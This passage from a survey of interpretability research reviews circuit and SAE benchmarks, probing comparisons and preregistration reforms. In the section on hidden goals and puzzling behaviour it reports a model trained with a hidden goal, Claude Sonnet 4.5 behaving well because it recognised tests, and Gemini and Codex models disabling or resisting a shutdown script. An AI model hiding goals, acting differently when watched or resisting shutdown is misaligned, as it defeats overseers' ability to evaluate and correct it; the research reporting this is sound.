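One track compares methods for finding circuits. For a circuit C in a network N, faithfulness is

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)),

where m is the model's raw score for the right answer minus its score for the answer to the altered prompt, and ∅ is the network with everything ablated. A value of 0 means the circuit recovers none of the model's preference for the right answer, and 1 means it recovers exactly all of it. Mueller and colleagues measure f for circuits of several sizes, from 0.1% of the network's connections upwards. If k is the share of connections in the circuit, the two scores are

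CPR = ∫ f(C_k) dk and CMD = ∫ |1 − f(C_k)| dk, with k running from 0 to 1.

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher when circuits perform the task well, and the circuit–model distance (CMD) is lower when they behave like the full model. If f were 1.4 at every circuit size, CPR would be 1.4, but CMD would be 0.4 because the circuits favor the right answer more strongly than the model does. If f were 0.8 at every size, CPR would fall to 0.8, but CMD would improve to 0.2. CMD is therefore the more relevant score for explaining what the model does.

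Averaging over sizes avoids an arbitrary choice of circuit but gives large circuits most of the weight, because circuits with more than a fifth of the connections cover 80% of the range of k. Circuits with 1% of the connections or fewer, which might be small enough for a person to study, barely affect either score.

Mueller and colleagues also trained a network with a known circuit for identifying indirect objects, so the same methods can be tested both with and without a known answer. For this network, they report the AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen connection in the circuit above a randomly chosen one outside it.

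| Method | Known circuit, AUROC (higher is better) | GPT-2 small, CMD (lower is better) | Qwen 2.5, CMD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Estimating the effect of patching from gradients (EAP) | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP averaged over several inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| EAP averaged over several activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Learning which connections to remove | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
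| Comparing vectors without interventions | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

(Both CMD columns are for the indirect object task.)

EAP averaged over several inputs did best across all the tasks on both CPR and CMD. Methods that score whole components instead of connections did badly, because including a component means including everything it feeds into.

The known circuit gives a different ranking. Patching each connection scored best on GPT-2 small but worse than random on the known circuit. Comparing vectors without interventions tied with the overall winner on the known circuit but did far worse on both real models. Mueller and colleagues suggest that patching may have scored poorly because it is slow, so they ran it on fewer examples, and because it tests connections one at a time. One artificial network is also a small sample. Still, a researcher using the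 first column would choose a different method from one using the others.

Part of the disagreement comes from how the real models are tested. The benchmark replaces missing connections with activations from an altered prompt, which favours searches that do the same. On GPT-2 small, EAP scored 0.03 with these replacements and 0.29 with average activations (lower is better). On the known circuit, where the score depends only on which connections are right, EAP with average activations did slightly better, scoring 0.78 against 0.73.

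#### Finding variables

The other track uses interchange interventions to test claims about what an activation represents. Suppose the claim is that a certain activation represents the carry when a model adds two numbers. The carry is 1 in 17 + 25 and 0 in 30 + 47, so if the claim is right, copying that activation from the second sum into the first should make the model answer 32 instead of 42. The score, called interchange intervention accuracy, is the percentage of these interventions that produce the predicted answer.

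For DAS, Mueller and colleagues learned new directions for each variable. For the other methods, they learned which units to copy. The units were neurons (here the individual numbers in an activation), principal components or the features of published SAEs, depending on the method. They also tried copying the whole activation. The table gives averages over layers.

| Variable and model | DAS | Plain neurons | Principal components | SAE features | Whole activation |
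|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the answer, simple questions, Gemma 2 | 77 | 63 | 52 | 51 | 44 |
| Position of the answer, science questions, Gemma 2 | 76 | 63 | 64 | 54 | 43 |
| Continent of a city, Gemma 2 | 75 | 66 | 63 | 64 | 48 |
| Carried digit, Llama 3.1 | 54 | 47 | 37 | 38 | 35 |

SAE features generally did no better than plain neurons, and often did worse. This is disappointing for SAEs, because their purpose is to provide better units than neurons. But the test covered only variables that the researchers had specified in advance, and an SAE might still reveal something nobody had thought to look for. DAS did best, which is unsurprising, as Mueller and colleagues point out, because it was the only method that used the variable to learn its features.

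On Gemma 2, every method performed at about chance on the carry in addition. The methods may have missed the carry, or the model may add numbers without one. A benchmark on a real model can't settle this, whereas researchers would know whether a compiled network used a carry.

### The 2025 shared task

The BlackboxNLP workshop used the benchmark for an open competition in 2025. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports ten methods from four teams. In the circuit track, one team averaged the scores of several search methods. This raised CPR on the indirect object task in Qwen 2.5 to 1.88, from 1.63 for the best earlier method. Another team, which included two of the organisers, recalculated each connection's effect on resampled data and discarded connections whose effect changed sign. Its circuits did especially well on CMD. A third team scored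 whole paths through the network. It matched the best CMD on GPT-2 small, 0.02, but got 0.57 on Qwen 2.5, not much better than random.

There was no clear winner, and results are missing for many combinations of method and model, perhaps because the teams lacked the computing power to run them. CMD also improved only slightly where earlier methods already scored close to zero.

The only team in the variable track made larger gains by adding nonlinear functions to DAS. On Llama 3.1, its simpler method raised the average score from 58 to 70 for a city's country and from 63 to 72 for the city's language. But Sutter and colleagues had shown that a flexible enough map can find a variable that the model doesn't have. Arad and colleagues cite this result and ask for more controls. The simpler method did about as well as a more flexible one, which is mildly reassuring, but the leaderboard can't show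 whether either found something the model uses.

### Testing the benchmark for sparse autoencoders

*SAEBench* (2025) collects eight kinds of measure for comparing SAEs. They include how well an SAE reconstructs activations, how well a language model can explain its features, a version of the RAVEL task and how well a few features predict a property of the text. Two others test interventions:

- **Spurious correlation removal (SCR).** Train a probe for profession on biased data in which, for example, every doctor is a man. Then ablate the SAE features most associated with gender and measure how much of the bias disappears.
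- **Targeted probe perturbation (TPP).** Train a probe for each of several professions. Then ablate the features that matter most for one of them and check that the other probes still work.

David Chanin, who had helped to build the benchmark, audited six of its measures the following year. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, a single-author preprint that has not been peer reviewed, starts by scoring the same SAE five times with different random seeds. Any variation in these scores is noise. If s is their standard deviation, two SAEs scored once each must differ by about

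2.78 · √2 · s ≈ 3.93 · s

before the difference is reliable at the 95% level. For TPP with 50 features ablated, that comes to 0.083, when the average score was only 0.094. For the best measure, which uses features to predict properties in 113 datasets, the threshold was below 0.01.

Chanin then evaluated SAEs at different points in training. With 500 features ablated, both SCR and TPP fell as training went on, as if training made the SAEs worse. Chanin also trained four similar variants of one design three times each. Only seven of 34 scores distinguished the variants with confidence, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several other scores, including one for predicting a property from a single feature, a different variant scored best in each of the three training runs.

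Chanin tested whether the scores measure quality at all by using artificial activations. Each activation is a sparse sum of some of 16,384 known directions dᵢ, so these directions are the true features. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on them, each with 4,096 features. Chanin then paired every SAE direction wⱼ with a different true direction so that the pairs matched as closely as possible. The average of |cos(wⱼ, dᵢ)| over the pairs is 1 for a perfect dictionary. Chanin also built a perfect SAE by copying 4,096 of the true features.

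SCR ranked the perfect SAE below 11 of the 35 trained ones, even at its standard setting of ten ablated features. With 500 ablated, its rank correlation with true quality was −0.64, so better SAEs tended to score worse. This may be because a perfect SAE represents the unwanted concept with a single feature, and ablating hundreds more destroys information the probe needs. TPP barely correlated with true quality at its standard setting. Predicting properties from a few features worked much better, with correlations between 0.48 and 0.87 on most of the relevant tests. But on the easiest of these tests, nearly every SAE scored above 99% with 16 features, although their true quality ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

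Chanin recommends abandoning SCR and TPP. A researcher who tuned an SAE to raise either score could have made the SAE worse, which is a risk with early benchmarks. Chanin also cites a 2026 study by Anton Korznikov and colleagues in which SAEs with random features matched trained ones on explanation scores, property prediction and causal editing.

The artificial test assumes that activations are sparse sums of directions, which remains unproven for language models. When Chanin varied the artificial data, the correlation between SCR and true quality ranged from +0.90 to −0.10. The test also couldn't cover two of the six measures, because explanation scores need real text and the RAVEL task needs a real language model.

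## Comparison with simple baselines on practical tasks

Most SAEBench scores are proxies, and a good proxy score doesn't show that an SAE lets anyone do something new. In 2025, several groups tested usefulness more directly. They chose tasks that people might want done whether or not they care about interpretability, such as flagging dangerous requests, and checked whether SAEs did them better than the simplest alternative. They reasoned that if an SAE exposes the concepts a model uses, it should help with some practical task.

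### Steering and detecting concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested methods on two tasks. In concept detection, a method has to recognise passages that contain a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. In steering, it has to make a model bring the concept into its answers. The benchmark used 500 concepts at each of four layers in two open models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The concepts came from Neuronpedia's labels for SAE features, so each had an SAE feature that supposedly matched it. A language model helped produce 144 training examples for each concept, half of which contained it.

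The simplest method that works inside the model is difference-in-means:

w = (average activation on text with the concept) − (average activation on text without it).

A concept's direction w can be used to detect the concept, by computing wᵀh for each token's activations h, and to steer the model, by adding a multiple of w to the activations, h′ = h + αw. An SAE feature can serve both purposes in much the same way, but the SAE learns its directions without labelled examples.

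A language model graded each steered answer from 0 to 2 on three points: whether it contained the concept (c), followed the instruction (r) and read fluently (f). The steering score is their harmonic mean,

3 / (1/c + 1/r + 1/f),

so grades of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero on any point gives zero. This penalises a method that forces the Golden Gate Bridge into an answer but ruins the answer. The detection score is the AUROC, here the chance that a passage with the concept ranks above one without it.

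| Method | Detection (0.5 is chance) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights (LoRA) | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, which learns one direction for both jobs | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen using the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
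| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |

Asking the model to mention the concept worked far better than using any SAE feature, and difference-in-means beat SAEs at both tasks. Wu and colleagues invented ReFT-r1, so they had an interest in showing that supervised directions work, but they did not invent the two simple methods that beat the SAEs.

Much of the failure at detection came from the labels. When Wu and colleagues ignored the label and used the training examples to find the best feature, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. So the SAEs often had a suitable feature, but the automatic label pointed to a different one. Even 0.917 is hardly better than counting words, which suggests that the concept was often obvious from the words in the generated passages.

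Choosing a better feature for detection didn't improve steering. Linear probes show this gap more clearly, as they were among the best methods for detection but among the worst for steering. A direction that works for detecting a concept may work poorly for changing what the model writes.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that these results understate what SAEs can do. When they selected and labelled features with a supervised procedure, SAEs steered almost as well as LoRA. But LoRA did much worse than prompting in the original results, so SAEs would still not be the best choice. The procedure also needs labelled examples, and one of the main attractions of SAEs is that they normally work without them.

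### Probes on 113 datasets

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) looked for conditions where SAEs should have an advantage. An ordinary probe can use every number in an activation, so it may learn accidental patterns when data is scarce or poor. A probe that uses only a few meaningful SAE features might avoid this. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether a named athlete plays basketball, and trained probes mainly on Gemma 2 9B.

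Each SAE probe was a logistic regression fitted to the 16 or 128 features whose average activations differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples. The baselines were logistic regression on the ordinary activations and four other standard classifiers.

With so many probes, one of the SAE probes will probably win on some datasets by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore chose probes without using the test data. They picked whichever method did best on a validation set, first from the baselines alone and then from the baselines plus SAE probes. If SAE probes are useful, adding them to the options should raise the test score, but it can also lower it. Suppose the best baseline scores 0.90 on both sets, while an SAE probe scores 0.91 on the validation set and 0.88 on the test set. They would then pick the SAE probe, and the test score would fall from 0.90 to 0.88.

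With plentiful, balanced data, this procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. The harder conditions didn't help SAEs either:

| Condition | What varied | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | From 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain |
| Unbalanced data | From 5% to 95% "yes" examples | No average gain |
| Noisy labels | Up to half the labels flipped | No average gain |
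| Shifted data | Test examples in another language, with altered names and so on | Often worse than logistic regression |

For the last two conditions, Kantamneni and colleagues compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, because validation data with the wrong labels or from the wrong distribution is a poor basis for choosing a method.

They also investigated why the SAE probes performed poorly on shifted data. One probe, which detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences, used eight features, including one for mentions of living rooms and one for materials used in scientific experiments. A language model ranked the features by how relevant their descriptions were. Keeping only the top feature improved performance on the shifted data by 0.024 for this task and by 0.052 for another, so irrelevant features caused part of the poor performance.

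Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods did about as well as SAEs at finding faults in datasets and detecting properties spread over several words, two tasks on which SAEs had looked promising. In a post about the work, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they say they had wanted SAEs to outperform the baselines, but promising results repeatedly misled them. Each time they worked hard on the baseline, the advantage disappeared.

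### Detecting harmful intent

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had invested heavily in SAEs and released the Gemma Scope collection, which both of these studies used. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported the team's own attempt to use SAEs to detect harmful requests. The probes had to cope with jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request or try to persuade the model to comply. They also had to recognise harmless requests that contain harmful text, such as a request to count the words in "How do I build a bomb?"

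Smith and colleagues trained the probes on 4,046 examples with four kinds of jailbreak, then tested them on 3,850 examples from other datasets, with two new jailbreaks and new harmless requests. A linear probe on the ordinary activations was nearly perfect, even on the new data. A probe on a single SAE feature couldn't fit even the training data. Probes on about 20 features fit the training data and did well on similar examples, but were distinctly worse on the new data.

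Part of the gap arose because the Gemma Scope SAEs had not been trained on the model's own conversations. Further training on chat data closed about half the gap to the linear probe. Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations. It too did significantly worse on new data than a probe on the original activations, so the gap was not caused only by restricting the probe to a few features. The SAE was probably also discarding information that the task needed.

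SAEs did help to clean the data by revealing formatting differences, such as ending in brackets, that gave away whether some prompts were harmful. Removing these clues also helped the linear probe, so the comparison is slightly unfair to SAEs. But Smith and colleagues concede that they could plausibly have found the clues without an SAE.

The team then gave basic research on SAEs lower priority. Smith and colleagues say that their own result would not have justified this by itself, and that negative results from other groups on probing, steering and making models forget dangerous knowledge also influenced them. These groups were not entirely independent, since Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both probing studies and all the main experiments relied on Gemma Scope. Smith and colleagues expect SAEs to remain useful in some situations and name Matryoshka SAEs, a newer design, as a promising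 improvement. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* is more cautious about newer designs, warning that better reconstruction may not improve results on practical tasks.

### What the failed comparisons test

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, objected that probing was the wrong test. He argued that even a perfect SAE, one that split activations into understandable features without losing information, might not give better probes, because the experiments tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, and that might be false.

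Another participant in the discussion pointed out that a linear probe is built to find whatever the dataset's labels define, but the model's own concept of harmful intent may be slightly different. An SAE that found the model's concept would then do worse on the dataset, even though it described the model more accurately. The participant suggested predicting the model's behavior, such as whether it will refuse, instead of the dataset's labels. This would be closer to a test of faithfulness.

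Marks thinks interpretability is most likely to help when no available data separates the concept of interest from another one. In his example, which is much like SAEBench's test for removing spurious correlations, gender and profession always go together in the training data, and a person switches off the SAE features for gender. But deleting gendered words also worked well on this task. Marks accepts that the task was easier than he had thought, but maintains that his argument still applies where no such shortcut exists.

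Marks and the DeepMind researchers agree that SAEs can help researchers find ideas nobody had thought to test. In one project, researchers using SAEs to study hallucination found features that seemed to respond to people and things the model knew facts about. Changing these features made the model invent facts when it would otherwise have admitted ignorance, or claim ignorance when asked an easy question. A probe couldn't have led them to this idea, because someone has to decide what a probe should look for. It is still unclear whether SAEs lead to better hypotheses than simpler methods do, and comparing hypotheses is much harder than comparing classifiers.

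### Neurons as a baseline for circuits

Researchers also use SAE features as the parts of a circuit because they expect circuits made of neurons to be too large to study. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that this expectation came from a poor comparison. Earlier studies had compared SAE features with the output of a feed-forward layer, where each value combines contributions from many neurons. The paper instead used the activations of individual neurons, before the layer combines them.

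Arora and colleagues tested both neurons and SAE features on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". They ranked the neurons or features by their estimated effect on this preference, kept the top k as the circuit and replaced the rest with their average values. Using neurons instead of layer outputs made the circuits about 100 times smaller, though they were still somewhat larger than SAE circuits until the team switched to a better way of estimating each neuron's effect. About 200 neurons were then enough to reproduce the model's preference almost perfectly, and removing them almost eliminated it.

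Another advantage of neurons is that they are part of the model, whereas an SAE only approximates the activations and leaves some error unexplained. But a circuit of 200 neurons that each do several things could be harder to interpret than one of 200 clear SAE features. Agreement in simple template sentences is also an easy behaviour. Arora and colleagues also tested slightly harder questions, which require the model to get from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. They found small groups of neurons for particular steps and could change the answer by altering them.

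### Hidden goals and puzzling behaviour

An auditing game tests whether investigators can discover something about a model that its makers already know. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden goal, then had other researchers who didn't know the goal try to find it. This kind of test suits SAEs better than a probing task does, because the investigators can't train a classifier for a goal they haven't thought of.

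Investigators extracted the goal, and SAEs were among the tools that could do it. But they also had a dataset in which a small fraction of the documents were obviously suspicious, and some solutions amounted to searching it for relevant topics. Marks considers semantic search a good baseline in this game. It finds documents by meaning, without looking inside the audited model. He concluded that training data is easier to understand without interpretability tools than he had realised. The exercise is therefore good evidence that people can find a planted goal when they have the data used to plant it, but much weaker evidence that they need an SAE to do so.

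Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe two investigations of unplanned behaviour in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). In the first, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0% when Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well during them. When Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs didn't improve on it.

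DeepMind researchers studied why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script meant to shut it down. They read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused by instructions both to finish its tasks and to allow the shutdown. When they changed the prompt to state that shutdown took priority, the model always complied, and they never needed to examine its internals. A different group later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clearer instruction, so the explanation may not hold for other models.

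### The pragmatic position and its critics

Based on such cases, Nanda and colleagues recommend that researchers start from a goal that matters for the safety of advanced AI and choose a task on which current models can show progress towards it. Researchers should then try the simplest methods first and develop complicated ones once those have failed. For open-ended work, Nanda and colleagues suggest that researchers check after about two weeks whether the new insight makes any objective task easier or at least lets them predict the effect of an intervention.

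They regret spending months in 2024 improving the balance between sparsity and reconstruction error in SAEs without knowing how small the error had to be for an SAE to be useful. They now want to judge even attempts to reverse engineer whole networks by practical results.

The policy makes it harder for researchers to fool themselves about whether a method is worth using, but a useful method can rest on a false account of the model. The edits by Meng and colleagues worked at layers where causal tracing had not located the fact. Korznikov and colleagues found that SAEs with random features do some tasks as well as trained ones, so success at those tasks can't show that a trained SAE has found the model's own concepts. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* also reports that, on artificial data, three of four SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features while accounting for about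 71% of the variation.

Similarly, in the Sonnet experiment, subtracting the direction might have made the model behave worse because the direction also carried something related to misalignment, and not only because the model stopped recognising tests. The 8% figure alone can't show whether this happened. Nanda and colleagues don't believe it did, but they say researchers need to check.

An explanation can be true but have no practical use yet, as with the account of curve detectors. Nanda and colleagues partly allow for this by counting a correct, non-trivial prediction as a task, and the work on curve detectors could have produced such a prediction.

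In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), OpenAI researcher Leo Gao defends the more ambitious aim of fully understanding networks. He compares practical methods to fixing a program by changing settings until it works. Such a fix may later fail without warning, but someone who knows why it works can tell which changes would break it. This matters because future AI systems may differ greatly from current ones.

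Gao argues that ambitious interpretability work does have ways to measure progress. One test replaces a model's real activations with those predicted from written explanations and checks whether the model still performs well. Another is causal scrubbing. He writes that every method currently scores zero on the strictest versions of such tests, so researchers have to use weaker ones. The strictest versions leave plenty of room for improvement, but researchers can't use them to tell which of two failing methods is closer to the truth.

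As evidence of progress, Gao cites his group's work on models trained to have few connections. The 26 attention heads in the circuit for indirect objects have 64 channels each, or 1,664 in total. In the new models, about half a dozen channels and neurons explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity. But the group trained these models from scratch to be easier to interpret, and Gao only expects the technique to extend to existing ones.

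One critic replied that full understanding is unattainable, because answering even one question with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure anywhere in the network that could change the answer. The critic saw little reason to call the goal ambitious if it was only to get more reliable answers than other methods give. A supporter of Gao's position answered that practical methods are also limited, because training a model against a warning signal encourages it to hide whatever produced the signal. The supporter argued that a deeper understanding of the model might hold up better under that pressure.

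## Reforms of research practice proposed from 2024 to 2026

Researchers who want useful methods and researchers who want full understanding both need ways to find out when they are wrong. From 2024, several groups proposed changes to how interpretability researchers plan their studies and test, report and check their claims. Most of the ideas came from statistics, psychology and medicine, where they were already in some use.

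### Statistical tests for circuits

If a circuit reproduces 87% of a behaviour, readers can't tell how good that is without knowing what an ideal circuit or a random one would score. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024), Claudia Shi and colleagues turned three requirements for a circuit into statistical tests. The null hypothesis in each test is that the circuit is ideal in one respect.

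- **Equivalence.** The circuit should outscore the full model about as often as the model outscores the circuit. If s_C and s_M are their scores on the same prompt, the null hypothesis is |P(s_C > s_M) − ½| < 0.1. Given enough prompts, a circuit fails if it wins less than 40% or more than 60% of the time.
- **Independence.** Once the circuit is gone, the rest of the network should be useless for the task, so its scores should be statistically independent of the full model's. To check, the researchers repeatedly shuffle which prompt each score belongs to. If the real pairing shows a stronger relationship than nearly all the shuffled ones, the circuit fails.
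- **Minimality.** Every connection should matter. Removing connection e changes the circuit's score by an average of δ(e) = E|s_C − s_(C without e)|. For comparison, the researchers add random paths to the circuit, assume that these do nothing useful, and measure δ for the added connections. An original connection should have a larger δ than at least 90% of them. The test corrects for the number of connections tried.

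Shi and colleagues applied the tests to six published circuits. Two come from networks that Tracr compiled from programs. The other four include a circuit that completes the list of variables in a Python docstring and one that continues "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a number above 73.

| Circuit | Network | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportion of "x" | Compiled | Pass | Pass | Pass |
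| Reversing a sequence | Compiled | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Small transformer | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Small transformer | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect objects | GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The results for the compiled networks are reassuring, because a test that rejected a circuit known to be correct would be useless. In an easier test, both GPT-2 circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections, so the failures don't mean that the other circuits are arbitrary. But the greater-than circuit stayed equally faithful after the researchers removed about half of its connections, so it was much larger than necessary.

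A weakness of the equivalence test is that it counts how often a circuit outscores the model but not by how much. A circuit that scores 0.01 below the model on every prompt therefore fails, while one that scores 5 points above it on half the prompts and 5 points below it on the rest passes.

A more general problem is that a circuit passes whenever the test fails to detect a fault. With few prompts, a bad circuit may pass because there is too little evidence against it, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study how often this happens in the equivalence and independence tests. A researcher who wants a circuit to pass therefore has a reason to collect less data. Reversing the null hypothesis, so that the researcher has to demonstrate equivalence, would remove this incentive.

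The tests also share the difficulties of ablation. When Shi and colleagues replaced activations with those from an altered prompt, removing all of GPT-2 did less damage on both tasks than removing the circuit alone. This did not happen when they set the activations to zero instead.

### Explanations as statistical estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls these circuit tests the closest existing example of what it recommends for the whole field. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to go beyond comparisons with random networks and treat every explanation as an estimate, like the effect of a drug in a trial. Researchers should state three things:

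- the queries, which are the questions about the network that the explanation should answer, and how much each counts;
- the admissible explanations, such as all linear probes or all subsets of the network's connections;
- the error measure D, which compares the explanation's answers with the network's.

The quality of an explanation e is then its average error over the queries q:

L(e) = E[D(the network's answer to q, the answer e predicts)].

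Existing measures already fit this description, though researchers rarely spell out the choices:

| Measure | Query | Admissible explanations | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy | Which label goes with these activations? | Linear maps | Whether the label is wrong |
| Circuit faithfulness | What is the output if we ablate everything outside the circuit? | Subsets of the network | Divergence between the outputs |
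| Interchange intervention accuracy | What is the output if we copy this activation from another run? | Ways to match an algorithm's variables to activations | Whether the predicted output is wrong |

In the last row, accuracy is exactly 1 − L.

After choosing the task, a researcher should report the remaining error, how much the result varies with the data and settings, and how the result compares with null models. The researcher should also state whether the claim is descriptive, predictive, causal or mechanistic. If several explanations fit equally well, the researcher should report all of them, not just the one the method returned.

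Méloux and colleagues distinguish two reasons why several explanations may fit. With probes and saliency maps, the usual reason is that the data don't constrain the explanation enough, and the remedy is to allow fewer kinds of explanation. With causal methods, the reason is often that the network has several pathways that can each produce the behaviour alone, and the remedy is to ask more questions. An explanation that is perfect on every question stays perfect when a researcher drops the hardest ones, so asking fewer questions can't reduce the number of perfect explanations.

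Most of these reforms require little compute. A researcher can shuffle labels, randomly rotate a layer's activations or randomise a single block without retraining the model, and can estimate uncertainty by resampling stored activations.

Méloux and colleagues answer five alternative views. In one, some researchers expect better methods to solve the problem without new statistics. Méloux and colleagues reply that many of the improvements so far, such as limits on a probe's capacity, were statistical remedies that researchers introduced one case at a time. Another is the realist view that a network implements one particular algorithm, which researchers should try to find. They reply that realists have an even greater need than other researchers for evidence that singles out that algorithm. A third is that researchers should choose the simplest explanation, but simplicity can't decide between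 two incompatible circuits that are equally small.

A fourth group treats explanations as descriptive statistics that make no causal claims. Méloux and colleagues accept this for purely observational questions, but the claim that an attention head copies a name is causal. The last group judges explanations by their usefulness. One objection is that a practical benchmark can also reward a method that has found nothing, as happened with random SAE features.

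The framework's weakest point, which its proponents concede, is that researchers can still choose queries that favour a preferred explanation, although readers can at least see the choice. The requirement to work out whether an explanation is unique is also hard to follow, because Méloux and colleagues leave the question of which tasks have unique answers to future research. An honest report on a large language model would often have to state that nobody knows how many other explanations fit.

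### Preregistration

In psychology, many published findings turned out to be false positives, partly because researchers had tried several analyses and reported the one that worked. If there is no real effect and a researcher tries n independent analyses at the 5% level, the chance that at least one looks significant is

1 − 0.95ⁿ,

which is 40% for ten analyses. Psychologists responded with larger samples, corrections for multiple comparisons and preregistration, in which a researcher records the hypothesis, the analysis and the decision rule before seeing the results. In a registered report, a journal also reviews the plan and decides whether to accept the study before the results exist.

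Interpretability researchers have many more than ten analyses to choose from, as Mahale's multiverse study showed.

An informal version reached the field in 2023. Alex Turner, who posts as TurnTrout, led a team studying a network trained to steer a mouse through mazes to cheese. During training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner, and the team wanted to know what the network would do when the cheese was elsewhere. They wrote down predictions throughout the project so that hindsight wouldn't mislead them. Before publishing, they invited readers to make predictions too, and Turner promised to share the results whether or not they were impressive.

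One question was whether a linear probe about halfway through the network could locate the cheese with more than 70% accuracy. Two readers put the chance at 60% and 70%. Another was whether the team would "conclude" that the network combined a part that seeks cheese with a part that seeks the corner. One reader declined to give a number and wrote "conclude what you want". The objection is fair. The team had set no rule for reaching that conclusion, so readers would have been predicting the researchers' judgement as much as the network's behaviour.

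In the same year, Jake Hofman and colleagues proposed preregistration for predictive modelling, the part of machine learning concerned with forecasting outcomes from data. A proposal specific to mechanistic claims followed in 2026. Bugaud, in *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, describes a procedure called Predict–Intervene–Validate:

1. Derive a prediction from the proposed mechanism, register it and test it on networks that played no part in developing it.
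2. Intervene on the mechanism, with controls, and report the size of the effect.
3. Check that the claim still holds in new conditions, without adjusting any settings.

Bugaud tried this on simple recurrent networks, testing a claim about parts of the internal state that stay the same whatever the input. On 300 new networks, 97.8% of the positive predictions were right, and they covered 92% of the positive cases. Of 15 candidate hypotheses, 13 failed to reach their preregistered thresholds. Without those thresholds, a researcher might have reported encouraging results for several of the 13. But the procedure is meant for claims about populations of networks, which are easy to train when the networks are small but unavailable to a researcher studying one large language model.

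### Preregistered studies of 2026

Chen's study of explanation scores and Mahale's multiverse analysis both used preregistration. The clearest example of a failed prediction is in *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (Richards, 2026), a single-author preprint that has not been peer reviewed. Richards predicted that holonomy, a measure of how much a space twists, would be greater in planes defined by two active SAE features than in planes defined by one active and one inactive feature. He measured it by carrying a pair of axes around a small loop in the activation space of Gemma 2 2B and dividing the rotation they picked up by the area of the loop.

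The plan set a minimum effect that would count as material and fixed the verdict for each possible result. If the whole confidence interval lay above the minimum, the data would support the prediction. If it lay entirely below, the prediction would be false, and if it straddled the minimum, the result would be inconclusive. A fourth verdict, "undefined", applied to comparisons that the data didn't allow.

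Measurements at 390 points showed that planes of active features had less holonomy, the opposite of what was predicted. The difference in log holonomy was −0.294 (95% interval −0.440 to −0.149), or about 25% less holonomy (14% to 36%) if the logarithms are natural. The result for a second prediction, about the order of all three kinds of plane in the study, was undefined.

The record makes it hard to claim that the theory had implied the reversal all along, but it doesn't explain why the reversal happened. The active planes used the most strongly active pair of features available, so the result could depend on how strongly the features were active rather than on their meaning. Richards leaves the cause open and keeps the checks he ran after freezing the plan separate from the verdict.

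In *HiPACE*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) had to abandon their preregistered measure of feature absorption, in which an SAE represents a family of concepts, such as apple, banana and pear, mainly by one shared direction for fruit. The measure depended heavily on the size of the family, with a chance level of one in K for a family of K concepts. They developed a new measure on 50 families, froze it, and tested it on families they had not used to develop it.

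At one layer, the correlation Zhang and colleagues were looking for was −0.68 in the first 50 families and −0.61 in the new set. At another, it was −0.93 and −0.91. None of 500 repetitions with randomly assembled families gave a correlation as strong. This is good evidence that the new measure wasn't merely fitted to the first 50 families. Zhang and colleagues explain the change of measure in the main text and promise the full record in a supplement, but they don't mention in the abstract that the first measure failed.

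Meeting thresholds set in advance shows little if the test can't fail. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026), another single-author preprint, set four thresholds for a complete account of a small transformer that tracks brackets. The account consists of the trained network's own weights, tidied up and labelled, so its weights match the network's automatically. Two further tests require a correlation above 0.99 between the predicted and measured effects of interventions. The originally planned method gave correlations between −0.63 and 0.59. McCann replaced it with one whose predictions must mathematically equal the measurements, apart from rounding, and the account then passed both tests.

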